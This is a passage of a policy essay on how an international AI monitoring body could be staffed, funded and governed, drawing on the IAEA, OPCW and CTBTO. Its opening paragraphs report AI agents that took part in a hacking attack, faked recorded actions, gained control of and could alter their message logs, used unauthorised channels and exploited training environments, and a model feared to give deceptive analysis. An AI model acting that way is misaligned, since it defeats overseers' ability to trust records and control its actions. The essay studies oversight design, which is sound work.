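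The records were not entirely trustworthy either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked some of their recorded actions, though only as small experiments. By 19 July agents had also gained enough control of a system storing their messages to alter them, and OpenAI did not copy those messages until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that anyone had changed them but could not rule it out. For a future monitor, ordering records to be preserved immediately may matter more than sending inspectors quickly.

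Three people could not read all the text, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself supplied about 5% of the agents. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. An international monitor would need its own model and permission to run it inside the company's network, so that the records stay there.

METR also admitted it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry.

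### What each proposed monitor could have required

The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose could have sent inspectors to OpenAI only if the US government had asked for them. Their licensing scheme would have helped earlier, because data-centre operators would have had to report customers who used frontier models for high-risk purposes. A hacking test with tens of thousands of agents would presumably have counted as high-risk. But the report would have gone to the American regulator, and other countries would have learned only what the regulator passed on.

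A treaty inspectorate that counted chips would probably have noticed nothing, since the chips were running the work OpenAI had assigned to them. It would have needed something like the IAEA's special inspections, triggered by an incident. It could then have demanded logs that OpenAI left out of METR's inquiry, including those from after 13 July. Scher and colleagues' much stricter treaty would almost certainly have barred OpenAI from training the main model.

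Scholefield and colleagues' proposed conditional treaty might have prevented the attack, because it would have institutes test large models at intervals during development. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded the agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. A tester with training records might have noticed this, but one who could only question the finished model might not have.

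The EU's AI Office had the strongest legal powers of any shared regulator, but they took effect on 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack. EU law requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that this duty starts only when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the main model in the attack. The AI Office would have had a better claim to information about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. A mandate that applied from the start of training would also cover unreleased models.

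Neither the UN panel nor WAICO could have required anything of OpenAI, but American state governments could. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. California's attorney general opened an investigation after the attack and sued in November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the independent reports it had supported. A court can compel OpenAI to produce documents that METR never saw. But the case may take years, and California has no duty to share what it learns with Veldia.

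All these powers depend on somebody noticing an incident first. The Next Web reports that in a separate case, outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered that agents had taken over a German wiki. An international monitor would therefore need complaint and whistleblower channels like the AI Office's, and the right to open an inquiry based on the reports it receives.

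## Staff and money

A permanent monitor would cover many companies at once, so it would need a dependable income and a much larger staff than METR's three-person team at OpenAI. The organisations that monitor nuclear material, chemical weapons and nuclear tests have decades of experience in recruiting staff and raising money, but by 2026 all three were having trouble collecting what their members owed.

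### How large similar bodies are

The IAEA says around 870 people work in its safeguards department. Its *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives nuclear verification €171.4 million for 2026. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has less than half as much for all its work, according to its budget decision (OPCW, 2025). The test-ban organisation's figures are in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Public AI bodies are newer, and their funding was unequal in 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*.

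| Body | Staff and money | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | About 870 staff; €171.4 million in 2026 | Inspectors, analysts, technicians and managers; running costs only |
| OPCW | €82.9 million in 2026 | The whole organisation; verification gets €33.2 million |
| CTBTO | 325 staff at the end of 2025; $139.3 million in 2026 | The whole organisation, including its monitoring stations; staff on fixed terms only |
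| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million | Initial investment, with a promise to keep yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030 |
| US institute, now CAISI | $10 million in 2024/25 | One year's money, which Congress can change |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025; €46.5 million | Start-up money; the office also promotes AI and enforces the AI Act |

The CTBTO's total is approximate because it treats one dollar as equal to one euro. The AI bodies' funding is even harder to compare, because some of it is a one-off grant and some is yearly.

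Only about 275 of the IAEA's safeguards staff regularly go on inspections. The others analyse samples and satellite images, look after equipment or run the department. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites. That is about eleven activities for each inspector, and more in practice because some visits need several people. At the CTBTO, 218 of the 325 staff work on verification, and the other 107 work on areas such as law, finance, recruitment and diplomacy.

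FATF and ICAO look cheaper than they are because governments lend them experts. A FATF evaluation team consists largely of officials whose ministries still pay them, so much of the cost doesn't appear in FATF's accounts. This works because nearly every member has a finance ministry and a bank supervisor that can lend staff. But few governments employ anyone who can examine a frontier model, and those that do need these experts for their own work.

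### Competing with AI companies

An AI monitor would need engineers who can test models and interpret training records, and security specialists who can prevent the theft of what the monitor learns. It would also need lawyers to argue with companies about access, and investigators skilled at interviewing nervous employees. Governments already employ plenty of lawyers and investigators, but AI companies also want to hire the engineers and security specialists.

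The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, offered about $8,727 a month, or roughly $105,000 a year. Its *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)* offered the head of verification $15,952 a month, or $191,000 a year. Staff of international organisations usually pay no income tax on their salaries, so this pay is worth more than the same amount taxed. But in 2025 Anthropic advertised for research engineers at salaries above $300,000, not counting any shares in the company.

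Governments have tried paying more. Britain's institute advertised for senior engineers in 2025 at up to £145,000, more than half of which was a special allowance for technical talent. An international monitor could do the same, though it might then pay a young engineer more than its director of verification.

Some people will accept less money for work they think is important, if the employer can hire them quickly. Within 81 days of its founding, the British institute had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies, according to Centre for Future Generations. The EU's AI Office still had no head for its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. The British government set up its institute as a "startup within government", while the AI Office grew out of existing EU institutions and inherited their procedures. An international organisation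 would probably start out more like the AI Office, since its members will want a say in how it hires.

There are usually enough applicants. The IAEA received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy in the two years to June 2025, according to its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). But 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts were empty that June, up from 144 two years earlier, because a tight budget had delayed recruitment. An AI monitor would lose good candidates if a lack of money delayed hiring by a year.

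### Borrowed staff, time limits and nationality

Member states sometimes pay for staff themselves. They funded 57 junior professionals at the IAEA over those two years, under arrangements with sixteen governments, including the United States, China and Russia. An AI monitor could borrow experienced testers from national institutes in the same way. This would be quick and cheap, but a tester who expects to return to a government job in two years may hesitate to criticise a company that government favours. American intelligence officers also got into the UN's inspection teams in Iraq as staff on loan. Borrowed staff could safely design tests or train colleagues, but they shouldn't inspect firms from their own country or those firms' closest rivals.

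The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years, and the IAEA's rotation policy makes many of its contracts temporary. Such limits bring in people with recent experience and stop any one official from becoming too powerful. Seven years is a long time in AI. A tester who joined in 2019, when OpenAI's best model was GPT-2, would have left in 2026, the year of the Hugging Face break-in.

However, an inspector on a short contract will spend the final year looking for a job, quite possibly at one of the companies under inspection. An AI monitor might do better to offer five-year terms to most technical staff and permanent jobs to a small group who train newcomers and remember past inspections.

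Member states also care about the nationality of the staff. The IAEA's statute requires the agency to put competence first when recruiting, but also to consider each member's contributions and to recruit from as many countries as possible. The agency compares each region's share of staff with the region's share of the budget. By that measure, the Far East was 52 people short in 2025 and North America was 31 short. Of the 180 member states, 72 had no nationals in regular professional posts.

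Applying this to AI would be awkward, because most people who have trained a frontier model have worked in the United States or China. A strict quota for each team would leave jobs unfilled, but without any quota, many countries could come to see the monitor as an extension of the US tech industry. Limiting each nationality's share of the whole staff seems more workable than limiting it in each team.

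Training would help too. About 90% of the applications the IAEA received from its 122 developing members came from only 44 of them, so reserving posts for the rest would achieve little until more of their citizens were qualified to apply.

### Keeping a distance from companies and governments

Someone has to check whether a new inspector is secretly working for a government or a rival company. National security services are best at this, but if they did the vetting, each government could block its own citizens from being hired. The United States began similar vetting in 1953, with loyalty checks on Americans who wanted jobs at the UN, and a federal court ruled the programme unconstitutional in 1986. The monitor could ask governments for relevant information, but it should decide for itself and let the candidate appeal.

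Moves between companies and the monitor are harder to police, because the monitor needs people who have worked at the companies. An engineer from OpenAI will know where to look in the company's records, but may also own OpenAI shares and have friends there. The engineer could sell the shares, or put them in a trust if the company restricts sales, and stay off OpenAI cases for a couple of years.

An AI monitor also needs a rule for staff who leave to work for companies they inspected. An American bank examiner who has had senior responsibility for a bank must wait a year before working for it. The monitor could require the same and pay its former staff part of their salary while they wait. Without that payment, many good engineers would refuse the job, since a year is a long gap in such a fast-moving field.

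Temporary experts need similar rules. The IAEA had 280 consultants on its regular budget in June 2025, and had strengthened their contract terms on conflicts of interest and commercial advantage. The same few people in AI advise governments, companies and investors, so a monitor that applied such terms strictly might struggle to find anyone. It would sometimes have to hire experts who have conflicts of interest and publish those conflicts.

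### What AI tools could take over

AI could already do much of the monitor's routine work in 2026. It can write test software, search logs for unusual activity and read documents in dozens of languages. METR relied heavily on a model to go through the Hugging Face records.

Established inspectorates are moving more cautiously. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) describes a project to find uses for AI in safeguards, mainly to help staff cope with more work on a strained budget. The project includes rules for responsible use. The agency also wants outside help to teach its staff about AI, so it evidently expects people to supervise the tools.

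Much of the work is hard to automate. People still have to count chips, notice when an engineer is avoiding a question, and persuade reluctant companies to hand over files. They also have to check the AI tools they use, because a model may make mistakes or, as METR feared, give deceptive reports about what other models have done. Another reason to check is that nearly all the most capable models come from companies the monitor would be inspecting.

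Staff could check the AI tools by giving the same records to models from two rival developers and having a person look at every disagreement. This misses errors that both models make, which could be common if the models learned from similar data. Staff could also plant fake violations in the records and see how many the tools find, or read a random sample of the records the tools have cleared.

The random sample gives outsiders a figure they can understand, though it may not reassure them. Suppose a model reads 70,000 messages, about as many as METR received, and finds nothing wrong. Staff then read 300 of them at random and also find nothing. They can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the messages contain a problem, but that could still mean almost 700 messages. To lower that limit to 70, they would have to read about 3,000. AI can therefore save the monitor a lot of reading,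 but the saving shrinks quickly when even a few missed violations would matter.

### Members' dues

Most international organisations rely on assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed scale. The UN's scale mainly follows national income, with reductions for poorer countries and a ceiling of 22% for any one state. Assessed contributions give an inspectorate a regular income that doesn't depend on pleasing a particular firm. They also give the members collective control over how much inspecting it can do.

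For example, members of the chemical weapons organisation approved 210 inspections of chemical plants for 2026, down from the usual 241, while keeping their dues flat. India objected in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that the organisation could have afforded all 241 without raising dues.

China also commented on that budget in *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题10(e)“2026-2027双年度项目和预算”下所作的发言*. It described itself as the second-largest contributor, praised the freeze on dues and hoped future budgets would keep it. It also raised concerns about the number of industry inspections, but didn't say whether it wanted more or fewer. States could affect that number through the budget without objecting to any particular inspection.

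IAEA members froze the agency's 2026 and 2027 budgets instead of raising them by 3.8% a year for inflation, a difference of €51 million over the two years. Meanwhile, the agency was applying safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material. The G-77's *The Agency's Draft Budget Update for 2027* (May 2026) described the second year of the freeze as another 3.8% cut. A freeze would harm an AI monitor more, because its workload and its engineers' salaries would probably both rise faster than ordinary prices.

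### When members don't pay

A state that agrees to a budget may still not pay its share. On 1 December 2025, members owed the UN $1.586 billion, including $877 million of that year's dues, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The UN's 2026 budget abolished 2,900 posts. Scoop's *General Assembly Approves $3.45 Billion UN Regular Budget For 2026* (2025) reports cuts of about 15% in funding and nearly 19% in staffing. If the UN were to monitor AI, it would be asking members to pay for new inspectors while dismissing existing staff.

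The verification bodies have the same problem. Late payments caused a severe cash shortage at the IAEA in 2023. The shortage eased in 2024, but the EU later complained of an "unprecedented increase" in unpaid dues, to €124.2 million, about 28% of what members owe in a year. The CTBTO had collected roughly 84% of its 2025 dues by the end of that year, compared with about 95% in 2024. Only 104 of its 187 signatories had paid in full. By May, EU (2026) was asking for contingency plans in case the money never came.

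Late payments can leave an organisation with a surplus that looks like savings. The OPCW had €3.4 million left over from 2023, and it says most such surpluses arise because members pay too late for it to spend the money that year. It keeps a reserve of €8–9 million, about a tenth of its yearly budget, to cover shortfalls while it waits for payment. When it adopted the 2026 budget, 32 members were in arrears.

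The usual penalty for unpaid dues is weak, and an AI monitor could run out of money long before it applied. Under the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly only when it owes at least two years' dues, and even then the Assembly can make an exception.

Some states withhold money deliberately. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, after it admitted Palestine as a member in 2011, and UNESCO lost 22% of its budget. The World Anti-Doping Agency, which monitors drug use in sport, is a closer parallel. It gets half its public funding from governments and half from sports bodies. The United States withheld its 2024 dues of about $3.6 million after a dispute over how the agency had handled positive tests by Chinese swimmers. The agency kept operating on its other income, and its rules barred the United States from its executive committee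 while the dues were unpaid.

### Gifts, fees and levies

Governments can also give money voluntarily. The EU has given the CTBTO more than €36 million since 2006 for things like monitoring stations, equipment and training. Gifts often pay for improvements that the regular budget can't cover, but the donor chooses the project. The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget but relies heavily on outside help for better instruments and software. It estimates that everything it wants to do and buy for verification in 2026 would cost €223.7 million, of which more than €51 million has no regular funding.

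The IAEA is therefore looking for new donors, and may set up a fund to accept money, services or equipment from private companies. For an AI monitor, the obvious donation would be free computing power or free use of a model. This would be convenient, but a monitor that relied on one developer's model for most of its analysis would be reluctant to enter a serious dispute with that developer.

Philanthropy has similar advantages and risks. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered the IAEA $50 million from Warren Buffett for a reserve of nuclear fuel if governments gave another $100 million. They did, and the reserve is now in Kazakhstan. The gift was useful, but it also made one donor's idea a higher priority for the agency. In AI, some of the biggest donors to safety research, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. A monitor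 could accept such money for training or research, but probably shouldn't use it for inspections.

Trager and colleagues proposed an optional monitoring service, and charging the states that use it seems fair. The chemical weapons treaty similarly requires states with chemical weapons to repay the cost of checking their storage and destruction. Now that members have destroyed their declared stockpiles, the OPCW expects only about €248,000 from this source in 2026. A monitor that depended on fees would also have a reason to please the states that pay them. It could reduce that incentive by charging a fixed sum for several years in advance, regardless of what it found.

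A levy on firms would make the companies that create the work pay for it. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers are a precedent. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay the funds directly, and member governments report which companies those are. The funds can't bill a country's companies if its government doesn't report them. A levy on AI chips or computing power would have the same weakness unless the monitor had its own records of who owned the chips.

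A levy on profits might exempt some of the companies that most need watching, because several AI developers have made losses for years while training frontier models. The European Commission charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, so platforms that make a loss pay nothing, however large they are. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set the method for calculating it. The court let the existing fees stand while the Commission corrected this.

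Levies can give firms influence too. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and every five years the agency negotiates its targets for reviewing new drugs with the industry. The fees have paid for more reviewers, but the negotiations give companies a regular chance to press for faster reviews. An AI levy should therefore be compulsory, at a rate governments fix in law, and the firms that pay it should have no right to negotiate how inspectors do their work.

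Finally, the monitor's host country can help with the costs. Austria built the Vienna International Centre for the IAEA and other UN bodies and charged them one schilling a year in rent. The IAEA still expects to spend €36.1 million on shared services there in 2026. A host also decides who gets a visa. In 1988 the United States refused one to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved its meeting to Geneva to hear him. An AI monitor could also move a meeting, but its secure computers would be harder to move.

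### A monitor with 200 staff

Suppose ten states set up a monitor with 200 employees to cover fifteen firms. The two largest members are home to fourteen of the firms. The other firm is in Veldia, the invented country of four million people. The monitor might divide its staff like this:

| Work | Staff |
|---|---|
| Testing models | 50 |
| Inspecting data centres and company records | 45 |
| Analysing data, incidents and tip-offs | 25 |
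| Computer security | 25 |
| Training and contact with member states | 15 |
| Legal work | 12 |
| Management, finance, recruitment and internal audit | 28 |

There are three inspectors for each firm, 45 in all. METR's team at OpenAI was the same size, but the monitor's analysts could join the inspectors after a serious incident. Testers, inspectors and analysts make up 60% of the staff, slightly less than the CTBTO's 67% for verification, mainly because the monitor needs such a large security team.

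If the 100 testers, analysts and security specialists cost $350,000 each, including pensions and insurance, and the other 100 employees cost $180,000 each, staff will cost $53 million a year. Computing adds $20 million, secure offices and equipment $10 million, travel and training $5 million, and outside reviewers and legal cases $4.5 million. If 20 specialists leave each year and receive $125,000 each while they wait to join a company, that adds $2.5 million. With $5 million for the reserve, the total is $100 million a year.

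This is $500,000 per employee, compared with about $430,000 at the CTBTO, which also maintains stations all over the world. If the monitor offered less competitive pay, so that specialists cost only $180,000 each, its budget would fall by $17 million, but it might then be unable to recruit people whom the companies also want to hire.

The members could split the cost equally, use rates loosely modelled on the UN's, or charge firms according to their computing power. For the second option, we assume UN rates of 22% and 20% for the two largest members, 17.95% for the other seven states combined, and 0.05% for Veldia. These total only 60%, so every member's share has to rise to cover the full cost. For the third option, we assume that the largest member's eight firms have 62.8% of the computing power, the second-largest member's six firms have 37.1%, and Veldia's developer has 0.1%.

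| Who pays | Equal shares | UN-style scale | Levy on computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member | $10 million | $36.7 million | $62.8 million from its firms |
| Second-largest member | $10 million | $33.3 million | $37.1 million from its firms |
| Seven other members | $70 million in all | $29.9 million in all | Nothing |
| Veldia | $10 million | $83,000 | $100,000 from its developer |

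Equal shares would cost Veldia $2.50 per citizen, a lot for a country with a single developer. Under the UN-style scale, it would get access to a $100 million organisation for less than the cost of employing one engineer. The saving that Trager and colleagues promise to small states therefore depends largely on how members divide the organisation's costs.

The levy would be a small expense for the industry. If the fifteen firms together spent $200 billion a year on computing, they would pay 50 cents for every $1,000 they spent. But the two largest members would have to collect nearly all of it, and seven states would vote on a budget that neither they nor their firms paid into.

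A $10 million reserve would be about the same share of the monitor's budget as the OPCW's reserve is of its own. If the largest member refused to pay, or stopped its firms from paying, this reserve would cover the whole loss for a year with equal shares, for just over three months with the UN-style scale, and for less than two months with the levy.

Under the UN-style scale, the monitor could use up its reserve, skip that year's $5 million payment into it, and halve its spending on computing, travel and training, and still be $9.2 million short. Staff cost an average of $265,000 each, so it would have to do without about 35 people for the full year. If the boycott lasted into a second year, the reserve would be gone and the shortfall would rise to about 72 people, more than a third of the original 200. The levy would be worse because it would leave the monitor with barely a third of its income.

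The members could limit this risk by adopting the UN's 22% ceiling. The largest member's refusal would then cost the monitor $22 million, and it could get through the first year without dismissing anyone. But the third-largest member's bill would rise from $10 million to $18.7 million, and that member might reasonably object to paying nearly twice as much to protect the monitor from another member's boycott.

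Another solution is an endowment. If the monitor could safely spend 4% of the fund each year, it would need $2.5 billion to cover its costs. A levy of 1.25% on one year's computing spending would raise that much. No member could then close the monitor down by refusing to pay, which may be why governments wouldn't agree to an endowment.

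## Who controls the monitor

An endowment would stop a member from closing the monitor by withholding money, but somebody would still have to choose its director, approve its plans and decide what to do with its findings. The kind of organisation the founders set up would partly determine who has these powers.

### Four legal forms

Trager and colleagues are unsure whether their organisation should belong to the United Nations, as ICAO does. They point out that the five permanent members of the Security Council have similar interests in aviation, and that none of them wants more countries to have nuclear weapons. But some of the five have competing AI firms and might hope to learn each other's secrets through the monitor.

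A UN agency would be open to almost every country, so its findings would be hard to dismiss as the work of one bloc. But it would take a long time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957, even though the United States and the Soviet Union broadly agreed on its purpose.

An independent body of governments can start smaller and faster. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989 without a treaty, and FATF published its first forty recommendations the following April. But FATF can list a country for weak controls on money laundering even if that country had no part in writing the rules. A club of AI powers would face the same objection as soon as it criticised a non-member.

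The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which manages the internet's domain names, is a private non-profit. Trager and colleagues say it has been effective and has kept access open to all, though critics, including governments that want more influence over it, often say it lacks legitimate oversight. It has been a Californian corporation since 1998, and until 2016 it did its main job under a US government contract. In 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale of the registry for .org addresses to a private equity firm, and ICANN did so. Many charities welcomed the decision, but an AI monitor with the same legal form would answer to officials in the state where many leading AI developers are based.

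ICANN also controls something that everyone with a website needs. A non-profit AI monitor would have no such leverage over companies and would have to negotiate access with them, as METR does.

The fourth form is a public-private partnership such as Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries. Governments, vaccine manufacturers and charities sit on its board. Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, reports that it has helped immunise more than 820 million children since 2000. The partnership works well partly because everyone on the board wants more vaccination. AI companies on a monitor's board, by contrast, would vote on how closely it inspected them. Their engineers could advise on technical questions without a vote.

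If inspectors need a legal right to enter data centres, the monitor would probably have to be an intergovernmental body, since only states can grant that right. Huang, writing for Völkerrechtsblog, also prefers an intergovernmental body, because it can create binding duties and gives countries of the Global South equal standing in the main assembly. A non-profit could still do useful work while governments negotiate, and later hand over its methods and some of its staff to the new body.

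### Seats, weights and chambers

The IAEA gives the leading states extra influence through its board. Wasil and colleagues say 13 of the 35 seats are guaranteed to states with advanced nuclear technology, while Trager and colleagues say ten. The counts differ because the outgoing board first picks the ten most advanced states, then adds the most advanced state in any region the ten don't cover, which in practice brings the total to 13. All the members elect the other 22 for two-year terms, with a balance between regions.

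A state with a reserved seat still has only one vote. The statute reserves these seats for the "most advanced" states without naming them, so a country that falls behind can lose its seat. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, provided that other states still have a say. Someone would have to define "most advanced", because a Gulf state with many rented chips would rank high on computing power but low on models built by its own firms.

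Weighted voting can give a single country a veto. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), votes depend mainly on a country's financial share. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the biggest decisions need 85%, so it can block them on its own.

Consensus gives every member an equal power to block decisions, but Trager and colleagues note that in practice it tends to favour powerful states, presumably because larger countries can put pressure on a small one that blocks something alone. It can also paralyse an organisation. Wasil and colleagues mention accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the export-control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus. The IAEA's board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, a decision that Cuba could have blocked alone if the board had needed consensus.

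Abandoning consensus has a drawback too, because major powers may stay out. In 2007 a group of states gave up on deadlocked UN talks about cluster munitions and negotiated elsewhere, with a two-year deadline and a rule that allowed voting. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, count 111 states in the resulting convention and recommend the same process for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China never signed the convention. A ban can still do some good without them by making the weapon disreputable, but an AI monitor without the United States and China would have very few frontier developers to inspect.

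The Forest Stewardship Council divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so timber companies can't outvote everyone else by signing up more companies. A body that monitors AI might have chambers for governments, companies and civil society.

### One vote under three rules

Suppose a whistleblower tells the imaginary ten-member monitor that a firm in its largest member state has concealed a serious incident. The director asks for permission to inspect. The largest member objects, as does a smaller one that rents most of its computing power from the firm. The other eight, including Veldia, are in favour. If each member had one vote, the members would approve the inspection by 8 to 2.

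Suppose a five-seat board decides instead. Two seats belong to the largest members, and the other eight states elect the remaining three. If the country that depends on the firm holds one of those three, the vote is 3 to 2.

If votes are proportional to dues on the UN-style scale, the largest member has 36.7% of the votes and the second-largest has 33.3%. The seven middle-ranking states have about 4.3% each, and Veldia has 0.08%.

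The third rule gives the three chambers equal weight. Eight of the ten governments and nine of ten civil-society groups support the inspection, but only five of the fifteen companies do. Some companies would like to see a competitor inspected, but most fear that they would be inspected next.

| Rule | Share in favour | Share if the home state and the firm can't vote |
|---|---|---|
| Five-seat board, two seats reserved | 60% | 75% |
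| Votes in proportion to dues | 59% | 93% |
| Three equal chambers | 68% | 72% |

If a simple majority were enough, the inspection would go ahead under all three rules. If two-thirds were required, only the chambers would approve it, and one more no vote from a company would have made them refuse too, so one of the firm's competitors could decide the matter. With weighted votes and a two-thirds rule, the largest member can protect its firms indefinitely on its own. The second-largest has exactly a third of the votes, so it would need an ally, but even Veldia's tiny share would be enough.

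The last column suggests that the voting rule matters less than whether the accused can vote. If the home state and its firm cannot vote, the inspection gets two-thirds of the vote under every rule.

It also matters whether an inspection goes ahead when the council cannot agree. Under the test-ban treaty, an on-site inspection needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the executive council. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Under that rule, opponents in the example would need eight votes to stop the inspection and would have only one.

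The United States accepted this rule for chemical plants, so asking for it in AI isn't absurd. But nobody knows how the rule would hold up under pressure, because members have been reluctant to request challenge inspections. Fixed triggers, such as a reported break-in, may be better for AI because they would let the director start an inspection without a vote and without one government having to accuse another.

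### How the United States removed José Bustani

A director with such powers will make enemies. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In May 2000 its members reappointed him by acclamation for a term ending in May 2005. Less than two years later, the United States set out to remove him.

According to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002), the United States blamed Bustani's financial management for a crisis that had cut the organisation to 55% of its planned inspections. It also accused him of threatening punitive inspections at industrial sites in five countries that had complained to him, and objected to his offer of inspectors for UN work in Iraq. Bustani answered that the United States had itself imposed an inadequate budget.

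In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in Bustani. The motion got 17 votes in favour, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. It failed because it needed 28 votes, two-thirds of the council's 41 members. The United States then called a special conference of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

The 48 votes were enough to remove the organisation's head because the conference counted only votes for and against, and 48 out of 55 is 87%. The organisation had 145 members, so about a third of them had voted for removal. Under the council's rule, removal would have required 97 votes.

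The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's $60 million annual budget, or about $13 million, according to CBS News. *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (2002), an unsigned account, says that the ambassador told American staff that all US funding would stop unless Bustani resigned, and that Washington was prepared to "bring the Organization down". This account is second-hand, but an OPCW official also told Brugger of implicit threats not to pay the remaining dues. Fear for the budget may explain many of the abstentions, although some governments probably just thought Bustani was a poor manager.

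In his *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, Mahley (2002) publicly denied that the United States was trying to control the organisation and argued that no manager could survive without the members' support. He also produced a document that was awkward for Bustani, who had warned foreign ministers on 5 April that heads of international organisations might come to depend on the whims of a few big contributors. According to Mahley, Bustani privately offered on the same day to let Washington choose an American as his deputy. If so, the pressure was already compromising the independence Bustani said he was defending.

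The motive is still in dispute. The US official John Bolton led the campaign. The Sun Journal reported that a former deputy of his later said Bolton felt that Bustani "had to go", particularly because Bustani was trying to send inspectors to Baghdad. Successful inspections might have weakened the case for war.

Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that no court could review his dismissal because it was a political decision. The tribunal rejected this argument in July 2003 in *Judgment No. 2232*, holding that ending an official's contract early is an administrative act even if the reasons are political.

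The tribunal found the stated reason for Bustani's dismissal, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague. It wrote that officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change if members could dismiss a director whenever they liked. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a proper hearing before an independent body, which Bustani never had. The tribunal awarded him his lost pay up to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. It did not rule on his claim that the American threat to withhold money had made the dismissal an abuse of power.

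Bustani hadn't asked for his job back. By the time of the ruling, the OPCW had a new director and the United States had invaded Iraq. The ruling may have made later dismissals harder, but it was a weak defence against a large funder because it came fifteen months after his dismissal and had little effect on the United States.

### Checks on the director and the staff

An AI monitor could require a tribunal hearing before any vote to remove its director. A government that wanted to remove the director would have to make specific charges, and a panel of outside judges would decide whether there was evidence for them. Removal would then need the votes of two-thirds of all members, so abstentions would no longer help the accusers. If the charges were serious, the panel could suspend the director in the meantime, to protect the monitor also from a bad director.

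Control of the monitor also depends on how its director is appointed. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA's director general needs the support of two-thirds of the board and the approval of the full membership, which makes it hard for one bloc to install its preferred candidate. But directors who can serve again have a reason to please the states that will decide on their reappointment. Limiting them to a single term of six or seven years would remove that incentive.

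Outside auditors usually check an organisation's accounts, as India's national auditor does for the IAEA. A financial audit would not show whether an AI monitor was missing violations, so the monitor would need technical auditors as well. These auditors could reopen a random sample of closed cases each year and publish how often they disagreed with the original inspectors.

Findings need a publication date that neither the director nor the board can postpone, so that a member cannot suppress an embarrassing one. The IAEA sends its reports on individual countries to its board in confidence, but journalists often obtain them the same day. An AI monitor might as well publish its conclusions after, say, 60 days, with any objections from the firm or its government attached.

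Firms and states also need a way to contest a finding. International organisations are often immune from lawsuits in national courts, so a company that loses customers over a mistaken report may be unable to challenge it unless the treaty creates a tribunal. The UN's sanctions on Al-Qaida offer a model. Someone on the list can apply to an independent ombudsperson, and if the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off unless every state on the sanctions committee disagrees or the case goes to the Security Council. An AI monitor could treat an appeal panel's rulings in the same way. It should still inspect before hearing an appeal, because the evidence might otherwise be gone.

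Staff may disagree with their own organisation too. In 2019, leaked internal documents showed that some OPCW inspectors disputed the organisation's report on a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The OPCW stood by the report and found that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality rules. Syria's defenders have used the dispute ever since. If inspectors could attach a dissent to a report, as judges do, readers could at least weigh it against the majority's evidence.

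### Do independent organisations perform better?

Some political scientists would worry more about the monitor's staff than about its members. They expect international officials to use their independence to enlarge their budgets and influence, or to become so attached to their procedures that they forget what the procedures are for. On this view, states should control the monitor closely.

Lall, who also helped to write the proposal for an International AI Organization, argues that governments are the bigger danger. States set up an organisation to serve a common interest, but each is then tempted to use it for its own. *Beyond Institutional Design* tested this on 53 organisations in 2017 by comparing performance ratings from five donor governments with a survey of the organisations' staff. Lall's 2023 book extends the work to 54 institutions.

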